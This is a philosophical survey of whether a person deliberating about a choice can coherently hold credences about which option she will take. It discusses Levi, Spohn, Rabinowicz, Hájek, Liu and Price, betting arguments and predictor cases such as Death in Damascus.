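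If the astrologer had told her that she wouldn't choose pistachio, Kapitan would say that pistachio was no longer open to her. But she can consistently believe that she won't choose pistachio and that she would get it if she did, so consistency alone would allow her to keep considering it. A conflict arises only if she decides to have it, because she can't consistently intend to eat pistachio, believe that her choice will be effective and remain certain that she won't eat it. She then has to give up one of these, and it should be her certainty.

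Whether she can give it up depends on how certain she is. Say that Nora has a credence of 1 that she will take the train, and is also sure that if she decides on the bus, she will take it. Then her credence that she will decide on the bus must be 0. The usual rule for learning something, E, is to change one's credence in the train, T, from Cr(T) to

Cr(T and E) / Cr(E).

If her credence in E was above 0, her credence in T stays at 1. If E is that she has decided on the bus, the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined, so she couldn't use it to conclude that she will take the bus if she did decide on it. Levi distinguishes having a credence of 0 in something from being absolutely certain that it won't happen. If deciding on the bus has a credence of 0 but is still a serious possibility, she may have some other way of responding when she finds that she has decided on it. If she is absolutely certain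 that she won't decide on it, she has ruled out finding that she has.

This suggests that Levi's version of the weak thesis survives in a limited form. Nora can't coherently be absolutely certain that she will take the train while leaving the choice between train and bus to her deliberation, since that would mean being prepared to end up with either. She could still go over the reasons for taking the train, as a child might work out a sum whose answer she refuses to doubt, but she would no longer be reasoning to find out which to take. This is a requirement on coherent deliberation, not a law of psychology, so people like Hawkins can break it without noticing. It also applies to very few people, because hardly anyone is absolutely certain of her own choices. It allows the official to deliberate with a credence of 0.9999 that she will refuse, which the strong thesis would rule out.

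## Betting arguments against probabilities for one's own options

The official who is 99.99% sure that she will refuse the bribe has an option-credence. So does Nora if, while still making up her mind, she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will take the train. According to the strong thesis, neither should have one, because nobody who is deliberating should have any credence, even an imprecise one, that she will choose a particular one of her current options. Levi defends this thesis, as did the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977) in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*.

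The thesis allows Nora to have credences about what will follow if she takes one option or the other. She may think that she has a 10% chance of being late if she takes the train and a 40% chance if she takes the bus. But as Spohn points out, she then can't have a credence that she will be late, because her option-credence would follow from it. If her credence that she will be late were 0.19, and t were her credence that she will take the train, then

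0.1t + 0.4(1 − t) = 0.19, so t = 0.7.

The thesis covers only the options she is choosing among now. Levi would let her estimate on Monday how she will travel on Friday. Spohn was stricter in 1977. If he says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he takes this to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best, such as being offered 1,000 marks to do it. This may be right about shorts, but it doesn't fit the daffodil sale, where a student can think there is an even chance that she won't buy a daffodil without thinking there is an even chance that not buying one will be best. Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that Spohn later accepted credences about one's future actions, but not about present ones.

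### Measuring a credence by a bet

Levi's argument and one of Spohn's depend on a way of measuring credences that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, not by the strength of a feeling. He took betting as his model, and remarked that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

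Suppose a bet pays £200 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and Nora would buy it at any price below £90, sell it at any price above £90, and be indifferent at £90. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, which is 90/200 = 0.45. If she cares only about her expected winnings, this is also her credence in rain, because with any other credence she would expect to gain from one side of the bet at £90 and lose from the other. In general, if her credence is P, the prize is S and the price is C, her expected gain from buying the bet is P × S − C, which is zero when P = C/S. If the prize doubles, the price she is willing to pay doubles too, so her betting rate stays the same.

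The method assumes that the sums are small enough for each extra pound to matter equally, and that she learns nothing about the weather from the offer. In real life, someone who offers a bet on rain may have seen a forecast, so theorists imagine a bookmaker with no private information.

### When the bet pays for the act

Spohn argues that nobody has a betting rate for her own options, and Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose taking the train is worth £4 more to Nora than taking the bus, and somebody offers her a bet that she will take the bus.

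| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she takes the bus | Bus with the bet, compared with train without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £15 | 2/3 | £5 | £1 better |
| £4 | £6 | 2/3 | £2 | £2 worse |

She would buy the first bet and take the bus, but she would turn down the second, although the ratio of price to prize is the same. If these had been bets on rain, she would have wanted both or neither. For example, with a credence of 0.7 in rain, the first would be worth 50p to her and the second 20p. When the bet is on her own journey, she might pay £90 for a prize of £100, which nets £10, but refuse to pay £1 for a prize of £4, which nets £3. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the ratio, so she has no betting rate for taking the bus. If credences are betting rates, she therefore has no credence that she will take it.

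Liu and Price explain that such bets go wrong because Nora herself decides whether she wins, which she could not do if she were betting on rain. A bet on what she is about to do therefore adds a fixed sum to what the act is worth to her. The first bet is in effect a £5 reward for taking the bus.

Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. Nora could pay £10 for the first bet, then change her mind at the bus stop, take the train and lose her £10. She could rule this out if she were certain that she would always do what was best. But if she could also work out what was best, she would then be certain which option she was going to take, contrary to the weak thesis. Spohn surely doesn't want to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

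This objection is weaker than it seems, because Nora doesn't need to be certain that she will take the bus. If she buys the first bet, she ends up £1 better off if she takes the bus and £10 worse off if she takes the train. So the bet is worth buying as long as she is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that she will take the bus.

Rabinowicz also gives a version of the argument that needs only a probability. Before anyone offers Nora the bet, she thinks she will probably take the train. Once she hears the offer, she thinks she will probably buy the bet and take the bus, so the offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure.

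This version applies equally to next Friday's journey. Offering Nora a bet today on that journey would also change what she expects to do, yet few people would conclude that she can't have a credence about it. Rabinowicz considers testing her with a bet that she knows she will forget as soon as she has made it. The bet couldn't influence her on Friday, so what she would pay for it would show how likely she thinks she is to take the bus. But if she is deciding how to travel and whether to bet at the same moment, she has no time to forget. So people seem to lack betting rates for their current options but not for their future ones.

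Rabinowicz accepts this, but he denies that people therefore lack credences. If offering a bet changes a credence, we need another way of measuring it. Betting is a poor guide in other cases too. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* discusses bets that the world will end before the end of the year. Nobody could collect the winnings, so someone who thought this quite likely might still refuse to pay a penny for the bet. We wouldn't infer that she had no opinion on the matter. Joyce similarly holds that option-credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

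Someone could still insist that a credence just is a disposition to bet. Liu and Price agree that Ramsey's model, read in this way, doesn't allow option-credences, but they think it is easy to extend the model to include them. And if the strong thesis is true only because of how its defenders define "credence", it doesn't settle whether Nora can think she will probably take the train.

### Levi's argument from idle rules

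Levi also imagines offering the agent a bet on her own choice, but he argues that any credence she has in taking the better option must be 1. On the morning when taking the train has an expected utility of 8 for Nora and taking the bus 7, somebody offers her a bet that she will take the train. The bet has a price of 10 units of utility and a prize of 10. Levi treats the bet and the journey as a single choice among four options.

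| | Takes the train | Takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet | 8 + 10 − 10 = 8 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Declines the bet | 8 | 7 |

Even if the bet costs as much as the prize, she loses nothing by buying it and taking the train. At any lower price, doing both would be the best of the four options, and at any higher price she would decline the bet. She would therefore pay at most the whole prize, so her betting rate for taking the train is 1.

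If betting rates are credences, Nora is certain that she will take the train. Levi adds that she would pay exactly the full prize, not slightly less, so her certainty is absolute. By his version of the weak thesis, an option must be a serious possibility for her, so the bus isn't one of her options. The same reasoning applies to other choices, and it implies that the only options anyone has are the ones it would be rational to choose. The rules of rational choice would then never exclude an option, so people couldn't use them to regulate their own choices, as Levi thinks they do. He avoids this result by denying that Nora should have any option-credences.

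The previous section questioned the step from "she is certain that she won't take the bus" to "the bus isn't available to her". Rabinowicz grants Levi this step but disputes the claim about the betting rate. He imagines a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate. If the driver is unsure whether he will swerve, he won't be willing to accelerate, since he might hit the vehicle in front. So a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. Similarly, Nora may be willing to buy the bet and take the train, but at a price of 10 the bet by itself offers her no gain and a possible loss of 10. If she has the slightest doubt that she will take the train, she should refuse it. Rabinowicz thinks her betting rate depends on what she would pay for the bet by itself.

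In his 2007 reply, Levi says this misdescribes the choice. Nora has four options, and one of them is to buy the bet and take the train. Since she can bring about any of her options by choosing it, she can't choose this one and also wonder whether she will take the train. To consider the bet by itself, we would have to imagine that she can choose whether to bet but not how to travel. She would then not be deliberating about her journey, and Levi accepts that she can have credences about it in that case.

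Levi seems to be right that this is a single choice, if Nora settles both matters at once. But this makes it harder to see why the price should measure a credence. When she pays 10 for the bet, she shows that she prefers the train and can make sure she takes it, but not how likely she thought she was to take it. Levi himself says that such a betting rate doesn't reveal a degree of belief, and that his argument depends on the supposition that credences and betting rates coincide. Someone who rejects that supposition can agree with everything he says about the four options.

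Rabinowicz remarks in passing that Levi's reasoning, if correct, would prove more than Levi claims. Suppose that the train and the bus are equally good, and that Nora may bet on either but not on both. She would pay the full prize for a bet on either one, because she could then choose that option and lose nothing by it. Both betting rates would then be 1. But she can't have a credence of 1 in each of two options when she can take only one of them. As Rabinowicz notes, this would establish the strong thesis without the weak one. It seems at least as natural, though, to conclude that such betting rates aren't credences. Levi answers that no rational person would pay the full prize for *both* bets, and that we can conclude only that her rate for "the train or the bus" is 1. That would be a good answer if she had to buy both bets, but she can buy only one.

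Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses someone who is deciding whether to train for a marathon and considering a bet on whether she will run it. According to Vavova, she can bet on herself just as a bookie would, but doing so would be a mistake because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't. She might even make herself more likely to fail. This is a real danger, but there is a simpler difference between her and the bookie. A £500 bet that she won't run gives her an incentive to stay in bed on the morning of the race, while a bookie who makes the same bet can't keep her there.

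Levi concedes that Nora could have option-credences without being incoherent. She would be incoherent only if she used them to work out expected utilities, and so to set her betting rates, and if the rules of rational choice sometimes exclude an option. She could keep her 70% if she never used it in that way, but Levi calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does nothing for her deliberation. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects both the betting argument and the argument from idle rules, and suggests many possible uses for option-credences.

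### Agreeing to buy or sell

An ordinary bet interferes with Nora's choice. If she buys a bet on taking the train, she has a new reason to take it, and if she sells one, she has a new reason not to. Rabinowicz proposes a "betting commitment" to avoid this. Nora agrees to a price and a prize, and also agrees to buy or sell the bet, whichever the other party requires. She doesn't know which it will be, and she has no definite probability for having to buy. Every figure from 0 to 1 remains open, which is different from thinking that the chances are equal. We can imagine that the word "buy" or "sell" is already in a sealed envelope, so that the other party can't wait to see how she travels and then make sure that she loses.

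Let P be her credence that she will take the train, S the prize and C the price. If she has to buy, the bet is worth P × S − C to her. If she has to sell, it is worth C − P × S, the same amount with the opposite sign. So unless both amounts are zero, one of them is a loss. Rabinowicz assumes a cautious rule, which he takes from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, for people who can't settle on a probability. They should look at the lowest expected utility that each choice might have and make the choice for which it is highest. If Nora refuses the commitment, she gets 0, so she should accept only if neither buying nor selling would be worth less than 0:

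P × S − C ≥ 0 and C − P × S ≥ 0, so P × S = C and P = C/S.

Suppose her credence is 0.7 and the prize is £10. She should then accept only a price of £7. At £6, she would expect to gain £1 if she had to buy but lose £1 if she had to sell. We can therefore infer her credence from the one price she accepts.

The derivation depends on the cautious rule, and Rabinowicz notes that Levi uses a different rule. When two choices have the same expected utility, as accepting and refusing do at £7, Levi's rule compares their worst outcomes. Nora could lose £7 if she accepts but nothing if she refuses, so she should refuse.

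The claim that the commitment gives her no new motive also seems problematic. Suppose she has accepted at £7 and now has to choose how to travel. If she takes the train, the worst possibility is that she has sold the bet, in which case she receives £7, pays out £10 and loses £3. If she takes the bus, the worst possibility is that she has bought the bet and loses £7. By the same cautious rule, the commitment gives her a new reason to take the train. The two losses are equal only when the price is half the prize. She wouldn't have this new reason if she thought "buy" and "sell" equally likely, because her average gain would then be zero whichever way she travelled. But accepting would then be worth 0 to her at every price, so we couldn't infer her credence from her willingness to accept.

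Rabinowicz doesn't offer the commitment as a practical test, since people are hardly ever so completely uncertain about what somebody will require of them. He wants to show that option-credences can still have some connection with betting. His main reply to the betting arguments is that a credence needn't show up in bets at all, and that reply doesn't depend on this connection.

### Whether option-credences do any work

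Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't mention bets. Nora could work out the expected utilities of the train and the bus without any option-credence. According to Spohn, a decision maker chooses "the act he likes most - be its probability as it may". Decision theorists attribute credences and utilities to people because these help explain what people choose, and because we can infer them from people's choices and preferences. Spohn thinks option-credences neither help explain choices nor can be inferred in this way, so he sees no point in attributing them to anyone.

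Spohn uses this principle against Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives a credence to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Jeffrey's theory uses Nora's credence that she will be late given that she takes the bus. This is usually defined as her credence that she will take the bus *and* be late, divided by her option-credence that she will take the bus. But Rabinowicz points out that she could have the conditional credence without the other two, and Ramsey thought the same. Even an evidential decision theorist can therefore calculate expected utilities without option-credences.

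Spohn is surely right that Nora's being likely to take the train is no reason for her to take it. Joyce defends option-credences, but Liu and Price report that he agrees with Spohn on this and regards "I am likely to do this, so I should" as always a fallacy. But this shows only that option-credences don't belong in the calculation. Rabinowicz replies that Spohn would also have to show that they do harm. Suppose that at breakfast, before thinking about her journey, Nora believes on good evidence that there is a 70% chance she will take the train. When she begins to deliberate, she gets no new evidence against this estimate, and she doesn't normally drop a belief just because she has no use for it.

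Rabinowicz also thinks that option-credences can be useful, because someone with little time may reasonably spend less of it on options that look unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. If Nora dislikes cycling and has hardly ever cycled to work, she needn't think about her bicycle for long. However, the main reason for this may be her dislike, rather than her low credence that she will cycle. A man who has always refused to see a doctor will probably refuse again, but that is no reason for him to give the idea less thought. A low option-credence seems useful mainly when it reflects earlier deliberation. If Nora has carefully considered cycling many times and nearly always decided against it, that is some evidence that considering it again would waste time.

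The other use Rabinowicz suggests is more convincing. As someone deliberates and begins to lean towards an option, she may become more confident that she will choose it. Sometimes her growing confidence changes how good the option looks, as in the story of Death in Damascus, where a man who expects to flee to a city has reason to think that Death will be waiting for him there. A theory of how he makes up his mind would have to include his changing option-credences.

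Rabinowicz reports Spohn's answer that both uses belong to a theory of the *process* of deliberation. Spohn considers decision theory entirely inadequate as such a theory and doubts that an adequate one exists. This is a reasonable defence of leaving option-credences out of decision theory, and Spohn's 1977 principle was a rule about what decision models should contain. But it doesn't support the strong thesis, which is about people who are deliberating. If decision theory doesn't describe what goes on in Nora's mind while she deliberates, then the fact that it doesn't need her 70% credence is no evidence that she lacks it.

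## Whether a deliberating agent has gaps in its credences

Spohn's argument implies that Nora's 70% credence that she will take the train has no role in decision theory, but according to the strong thesis she doesn't even have that credence while she deliberates. She had it at breakfast, but on this view she loses it when she starts to deliberate and gets a new credence, close to 1, once she has decided on the train. In between she has a gap, which means that she has no credence at all that she will take the train. This is different from having a credence of 0.5 or hesitating between 0.6 and 0.8.

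### How a gap spreads

Spohn's point about Nora's being late holds generally. If an agent has no credence in one proposition, she will lack credences in others too. Suppose Tom is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. In Hájek's version of the case, Tom's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so any credence Tom had in her worrying would also be his credence in going there. By the strong thesis, he can't have a credence in going there, so he can't have one in her worrying either.

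A looser connection has the same effect. Let A be Tom's going to Iraq and E his wife's worrying. He is 90% sure that she will worry if he goes to Iraq, and 10% sure that she will worry if he goes to Italy. By the rules of probability,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(E|not-A),

where P(E|A) is his credence in E on the supposition that A. Rearranging this gives a formula that Rabinowicz uses:

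P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)].

If Tom thinks there is a 30% chance that his wife will worry, then P(A) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. This commits him to a credence of 0.25 in going to Iraq. The strong thesis rules out that credence, so it also rules out his 30% credence that she will worry. He can still have a credence that it will rain at home tomorrow, because his choice has no bearing on the rain, which makes the denominator zero, and the formula gives no result.

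The gap can extend to future choices, although Levi normally allows credences about those. Someone who is choosing between pizza and Chinese food this Tuesday, and who expects to choose the same way next Tuesday, can't have a credence about which they will choose then.

It can even affect conditional credences, which the strong thesis was not meant to restrict. Suppose that, besides the 90% and the 10%, Tom would be 75% sure that he had gone to Iraq on the supposition that his wife was worried, and about 4% sure (exactly 1/28) on the supposition that she wasn't. Rabinowicz, crediting Levi, points out that four such figures determine the rest. Tom's are consistent only if P(A) is 0.25 and P(E) is 0.3, so he has to give up at least one of the four. He can still choose, because he needs only the 90% and the 10% to compare the two holidays. But it seems strange that he must give up an inference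 that any neighbour could draw from seeing his wife's face.

Sometimes the agent needs the missing credence to make the decision. Rabinowicz mentions Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's problem of the absent-minded driver. The driver passes exits that look alike and can't remember whether he has already passed one. To judge whether to drive on, he needs to estimate how likely he is to turn off at a later exit. But he expects to think there exactly as he does now, so that estimate is also an estimate of how likely he is to turn off now.

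### Hájek's objections

Spohn and Levi both accept that the gaps spread, but Hájek thinks we should give up the strong thesis instead. Someone deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and credences are the usual way of representing uncertainty. She can also compare how likely she is to do different things. While choosing a wine, she can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Levi could accept the comparison with port, which follows from logic alone, but the one with petrol seems to require an opinion about what she will do.

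Hájek also argues that gaps conflict with the usual rule for learning from evidence. The rule never deletes a credence, but Nora's disappears when she begins to deliberate, even though she has learnt nothing that counts against it. When she chooses the train, she learns something in which she had no credence. Applying the rule would then mean dividing by an undefined value, so it can't produce a new credence.

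The strong thesis also conflicts with Reflection, the principle that your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have later. For example, if you think a forecast is equally likely to leave you 80% or 20% confident of rain, you should now be 50% confident. Suppose that at noon you have a credence of 0.5 that you will order red wine tonight, and you know that at seven you will be deliberating about it. The strong thesis implies that you will then have no credence about whether you will order it, so your 0.5 has no later credence to match.

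These two objections are only as strong as the rules they rely on, but another needs no general principle. Nora reads a study of commuters and becomes 70% confident that the person it calls number 14 will take the train tomorrow. Then she realizes that she *is* number 14. If she is deliberating about tomorrow's journey, the view that deliberating agents have gaps in their credences implies that she loses this credence, even though she has only learned something new. And if she knows only that she is either number 14 or number 15, she has no good reason to keep a credence about one and drop the other. Hájek concludes that to be safe she would have to drop both, even if she were 99.9% sure which of them she was.

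While an agent deliberates, other people can still predict what she will do. The philosopher Huw Price argued that the agent herself has no evidence about her choice, or that her authority over it "trumps" any prediction. Hájek replies that she has the same evidence as onlookers, such as her past choices, and usually more, since she may notice a slight leaning that nobody else can detect. He adds that if her authority trumps other evidence, then the onlookers, rather than the agent, should have no credence about what she will choose.

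### Miss Marple in the garden

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it until she discovers new evidence at lunch. While she is working out what the evidence means, it would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident. That was her credence before lunch, and she will not have a definite view again until tea.

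Her credence has disappeared and will come back, and the usual rule for learning doesn't describe either change. If she thinks the murderer will strike again, her credence that the butler will strike again is suspended too. She could have foreseen all this before lunch, contrary to Reflection. Liu and Price conclude that the rules describe someone who updates instantly, and that anyone who takes time to think will have gaps in their credences.

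This is a good answer to the complaint that the strong thesis breaks the rules. But Marple's gap seems less complete than the one the thesis requires. If the butler offers her a sherry in the garden, she will surely refuse it, because she thinks he may well be a murderer. Liu and Price allow that we could describe her as keeping her 75% credence but marking it as out of date. Her gap also exists only because she thinks slowly, and nothing in the story suggests that she *ought* not to have a credence.

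Perhaps choosing takes up so much attention that people can't also estimate what they will choose. Liu and Price illustrate this with two machines that move left or right at random. One tosses a coin inside itself and can think about the toss while the coin is in the air, so it can have a credence of 0.5 that it will move left. The other unplugs its own processor and tosses that instead, so it can't think until the processor is back in place. Whether people are like the second machine is an empirical question. Ordinary experience suggests that they often aren't, since someone reading a menu can say "probably the soup" and go on reading.

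### Toast for breakfast

Liu and Price therefore look for a deeper reason in what Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than into your own mind. You can't answer that way if you are asked what your sister believes, or what you believed yesterday. Moran extends the point to action. Someone who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what is worth doing. Her answer is still ordinary knowledge about a particular person, which she can pass on to anyone who needs to know her plans, but she has reached it by deliberating rather than by studying herself.

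Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision, and she may charge him for the toast if he says yes and then leaves it. His answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. He keeps saying he expects to order toast the next day and then doesn't order it. After a week of this, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today.

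Something is wrong with the second half of that question. Liu and Price consider some practical explanations: he may be unable to think about both halves at once, his expectation may be changing too fast to be worth reporting, or answering the first half may leave nothing to find out. But they think transparency explains the problem better. For someone deciding whether to have toast, "do you expect to order it?" just repeats the question of whether he will have it.

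But the guest could answer, "I usually do, so probably, but let me think." This doesn't help the owner take his order, but it may be true, and it doesn't commit him to the toast. Liu and Price could say that he briefly stopped deliberating to give this answer. The guest would then have to acquire a credence each time he turned to the owner and lose it each time he turned back to the menu. The philosopher Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz quotes, finds this hard to believe. He thinks that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we thought we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion.

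Transparency also seems to fit yes-or-no questions better than questions of degree. You can tell how confident you are that it will rain by considering how likely rain is, but you can't tell how likely you are to order toast by considering how good it would be. A person who only slightly prefers toast may order it every morning. This matters because the strong thesis is about degrees of belief.

Liu and Price accept that the thesis is false on some readings. If a "credence" can be a record of what someone thought before she began to deliberate, she can obviously have one while deliberating. If an "agent" can include the phone in her pocket, and the phone predicts her choices, that agent has option-credences. They think the phone isn't part of the agent because it doesn't share responsibility for what she decides, much as an onlooker who predicts an umpire's ruling isn't part of the umpiring.

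They also allow credences that come from earlier, tentative deliberation. They rule out only those an agent bases on evidence about herself while she is deliberating. So when Nora discovers that she is number 14, they would say that deliberating excludes the estimate she got from the study. But if she is 70% confident because she has begun to lean towards the train, they would allow that credence. This claim is much weaker than Levi's, which would rule out her 70% whatever its source.

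### Whether Joyce agrees with Levi

In 2002 Joyce argued against Levi that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. As Liu and Price set out the reasoning, Nora can regard taking the train as under her control only if she believes that she will take it if she decides to and won't if she decides not to. If she is certain of both, her credence that she will take the train must equal her credence that she will decide to take it. So if she has a credence about her decision, she also has one about the act.

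It doesn't follow that Nora has a credence about her decision. You can be sure that a glass would break if someone dropped it without having any view on whether someone will. Joyce therefore needs a further claim about how people make up their minds. On this model, Nora's confidence that she will decide on the train rises as she sees more reason to take it and falls as she sees more reason to take the bus. While they look equally good, she is equally confident of each. She normally stops deliberating when she is certain of one, and becoming certain is how she decides. Like Velleman, Joyce holds that such beliefs make themselves true, so that her growing confidence isn't wishful thinking.

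Liu and Price also ask why Joyce thinks it is a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should". Choosing an act just to prove one's own forecast right isn't obviously absurd. They answer that someone who does this acts on the fact that she made a forecast, which is like any other fact about her past. Her present credence can't be one of her reasons for acting, because while she deliberates she bases that credence on those reasons, so her reasoning would be circular.

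In 2007 Joyce added that a rational, deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she will probably do. Liu and Price think this is nearly everything Levi wanted. On both views, Nora doesn't find out what she will do by weighing evidence about herself. Joyce says she arrives at a belief, while Levi would call it a choice and keep the word "prediction" for beliefs that rest on evidence. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree only about words.

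That is right about how she makes up her mind, but some disagreement remains over what she may believe before then. Joyce says that she *need not* fit her beliefs about her acts to the earlier evidence. Liu and Price themselves find this too weak, since it leaves her free to consult that evidence. Joyce's model also gives her credences about her acts at every stage of deliberation, whereas Levi's thesis gives her none until she has chosen.

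### Resolving to do something hard

Vavova thinks that Hájek has refuted a poor version of the thesis and missed the reason for wanting a better one. Choosing a wine is easy, but people also make resolutions that are hard to keep, such as to stop smoking or to stay married for life. For example, someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions may be thinking of training for a marathon. She seems to be ignoring her evidence if she believes she will keep this resolution, but it is hard to see how she can sincerely make it if she believes she probably won't keep it. Vavova feels the same difficulty in advising women who want to become philosophers, since women made up only 16.6% of philosophers in full-time jobs, by one estimate from American figures of 2003. She doesn't want to tell these students to give up or to mislead them about their chances.

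She answers that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't make it impossible. Like Marušić and Schwenkler, she holds that the runner shouldn't treat her own chance of getting through training like the odds of a lottery, but should still take account of how hard the training will be.

Vavova sketches two ways to make this precise. On the first, the runner's credence that she will fail may be lower than the chance of failure that her record suggests. But if a hundred runners each had a 30% chance of success and put it at 50%, they would together expect 50 successes and get about 30. The students at the daffodil sale made a similar mistake. On the second, the runner's record is weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery, so she should be less sure that her chance of success is 30%. This seems more promising, because the record comes from other resolutions and she may go about this one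 differently.

Neither suggestion involves a gap. Vavova says that her view isn't the strong thesis, and her puzzle doesn't seem to support that thesis either. The runner's difficulty is whether she will carry out her decision, and Levi never denied that people can have credences about that. For Levi, an act is an option only if the agent is certain that choosing it will lead her to perform it, so finishing the training isn't one of the runner's options. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* reaches a conclusion closer to Vavova's, that the arguments against self-prediction don't justify banning it from deliberation but do suggest that what an ideally strong-willed person would do keeps some weight even for people who expect to fall short.

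### One part predicts, another chooses

Rabinowicz rejects the strong thesis, but he suggests a way to make it easier to believe. Perhaps one part of the mind forms credences and another makes choices. The part that makes choices needs information about how likely Nora is to be late if she takes the bus, but it has no access to her credence that she will take the bus. This would explain how she can lose that credence when she is choosing, even though she still remembers all the evidence for it and can have it when she is wondering about herself.

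On this reading, however, Nora has the credence all along. She would also have it on Price's later suggestion, which Hájek reports from a 2015 talk, that a deliberating agent's credences about her options are "muted", as if a clutch had disconnected them from her decision. Hájek rightly calls this a retreat from the strong thesis. Rabinowicz's screen would also have to hide more than the 25%, because Tom's choosing part could calculate that figure if it had both his conditional credences and his 30% credence that his wife will worry.

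Whether to call a muted credence or a half-formed intention a "credence" is mostly a question about words, but whether Tom can use the 30% is a substantive question. Suppose it is Thursday, and Tom could book either holiday now but wants to think about it until Sunday. He must decide today whether to invite his wife's sister to stay while he is away. Her visit would cost £30, and it would be worth £200 if his wife is worried and nothing otherwise. If his credence that his wife will worry is 0.3, his expected gain is 0.3 × £200 − £30 = £30, so he should invite her sister.

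If he has no such credence, he can only work out that inviting her would gain £150 on average if he goes to Iraq (0.9 × £200 − £30) and lose £10 on average if he goes to Italy (0.1 × £200 − £30). That doesn't help him if he hasn't decided where to go. Joyce's view lets him combine these figures into one average, and so does Liu and Price's, provided that his 25% comes from the way he is leaning. He isn't committing Joyce's fallacy, because he uses the 25% to decide whether to invite her, not whether to go to Iraq.

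Levi could reply that Sunday's choice is still in the future, so Tom may have a credence about it. But Tom is already weighing the two holidays and could book either today. If he may have the credence anyway, the strong thesis covers only the moment at which he chooses, not deliberation in general, and at that moment he has no time left to use the credence for anything else.

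## Choices whose merits change as the agent expects to make them

Tom's credence that he will go to Iraq helps him decide whether to invite his wife's sister, but it has no bearing on which holiday is better. But if somebody has predicted an agent's choice and acted on the prediction, what the agent expects to do is evidence about what the predictor has done, and so it can be evidence about which option is better.

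To see how, we need the causal version of expected utility. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, takes a simple form of it from the statistician Leonard Savage. We list the circumstances, K, that matter to the outcome but that the agent can't affect. The causal expected utility of an option A is then

U(A) = the sum, over all circumstances K, of Cr(K) × V(A and K),

where V(A and K) is the value of doing A in circumstance K. Evidential decision theory has Cr(K|A) in place of Cr(K), which is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does A.

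The causal formula contains no option-credence, but one can get in through Cr(K). Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever of two options the agent takes, and let x be her credence that she will take the first. Her credence that the predictor foresaw the first should be

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

The more she expects to take the first option, the more confident she should be that the predictor foresaw it. She is using her expectation only as evidence about something that has already happened, so she isn't committing the fallacy of reasoning that one should do something because one probably will. If the strong thesis were true, she could have no credence about the prediction, just as Tom could have none about his wife's worrying, so she couldn't work out the causal expected utilities.

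### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought this story into decision theory in 1978. In the version here, a merchant in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already picked a city, based on a forecast of where the merchant will be, and such forecasts are right 90% of the time. The merchant can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo overnight. He survives if he and Death are in different cities. Surviving is worth 1 to him, and dying is worth 0.

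Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is worth his credence that Death is in Damascus, and Damascus is worth his credence that Death is in Aleppo:

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8x
U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8x

If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, so he should stay. But if he is certain that he will stay, the values are reversed, so he should go. The two options are equally good only when x = 0.5, and then each is worth 0.5.

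That 0.5 is how likely he thinks it is that Death is in the other city, leaving aside what his own choice would show about where Death is. It differs from his chance of surviving, which he should put at 10% whatever x is, because Death will be in the city he goes to nine times out of ten. Causal decision theorists think the 0.5 is the figure that matters, because riding to Aleppo doesn't bring Death there. For an evidential decision theorist, both cities are worth 0.1 throughout, so the choice is stable.

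### Two boxes

Now suppose that Nora may take one of two boxes, and that an equally accurate predictor has already filled one of them. If it foresaw that she would take box A, it put 10 in A. If it foresaw that she would take box B, it put 4 in B. The other box is empty. With x as her credence that she will take A,

U(A) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x
U(B) = 4 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 3.6 − 3.2x

These are equal when 11.2x = 2.6, so when x is about 0.23.

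| Credence in the first option (x) | Aleppo | Damascus | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 |

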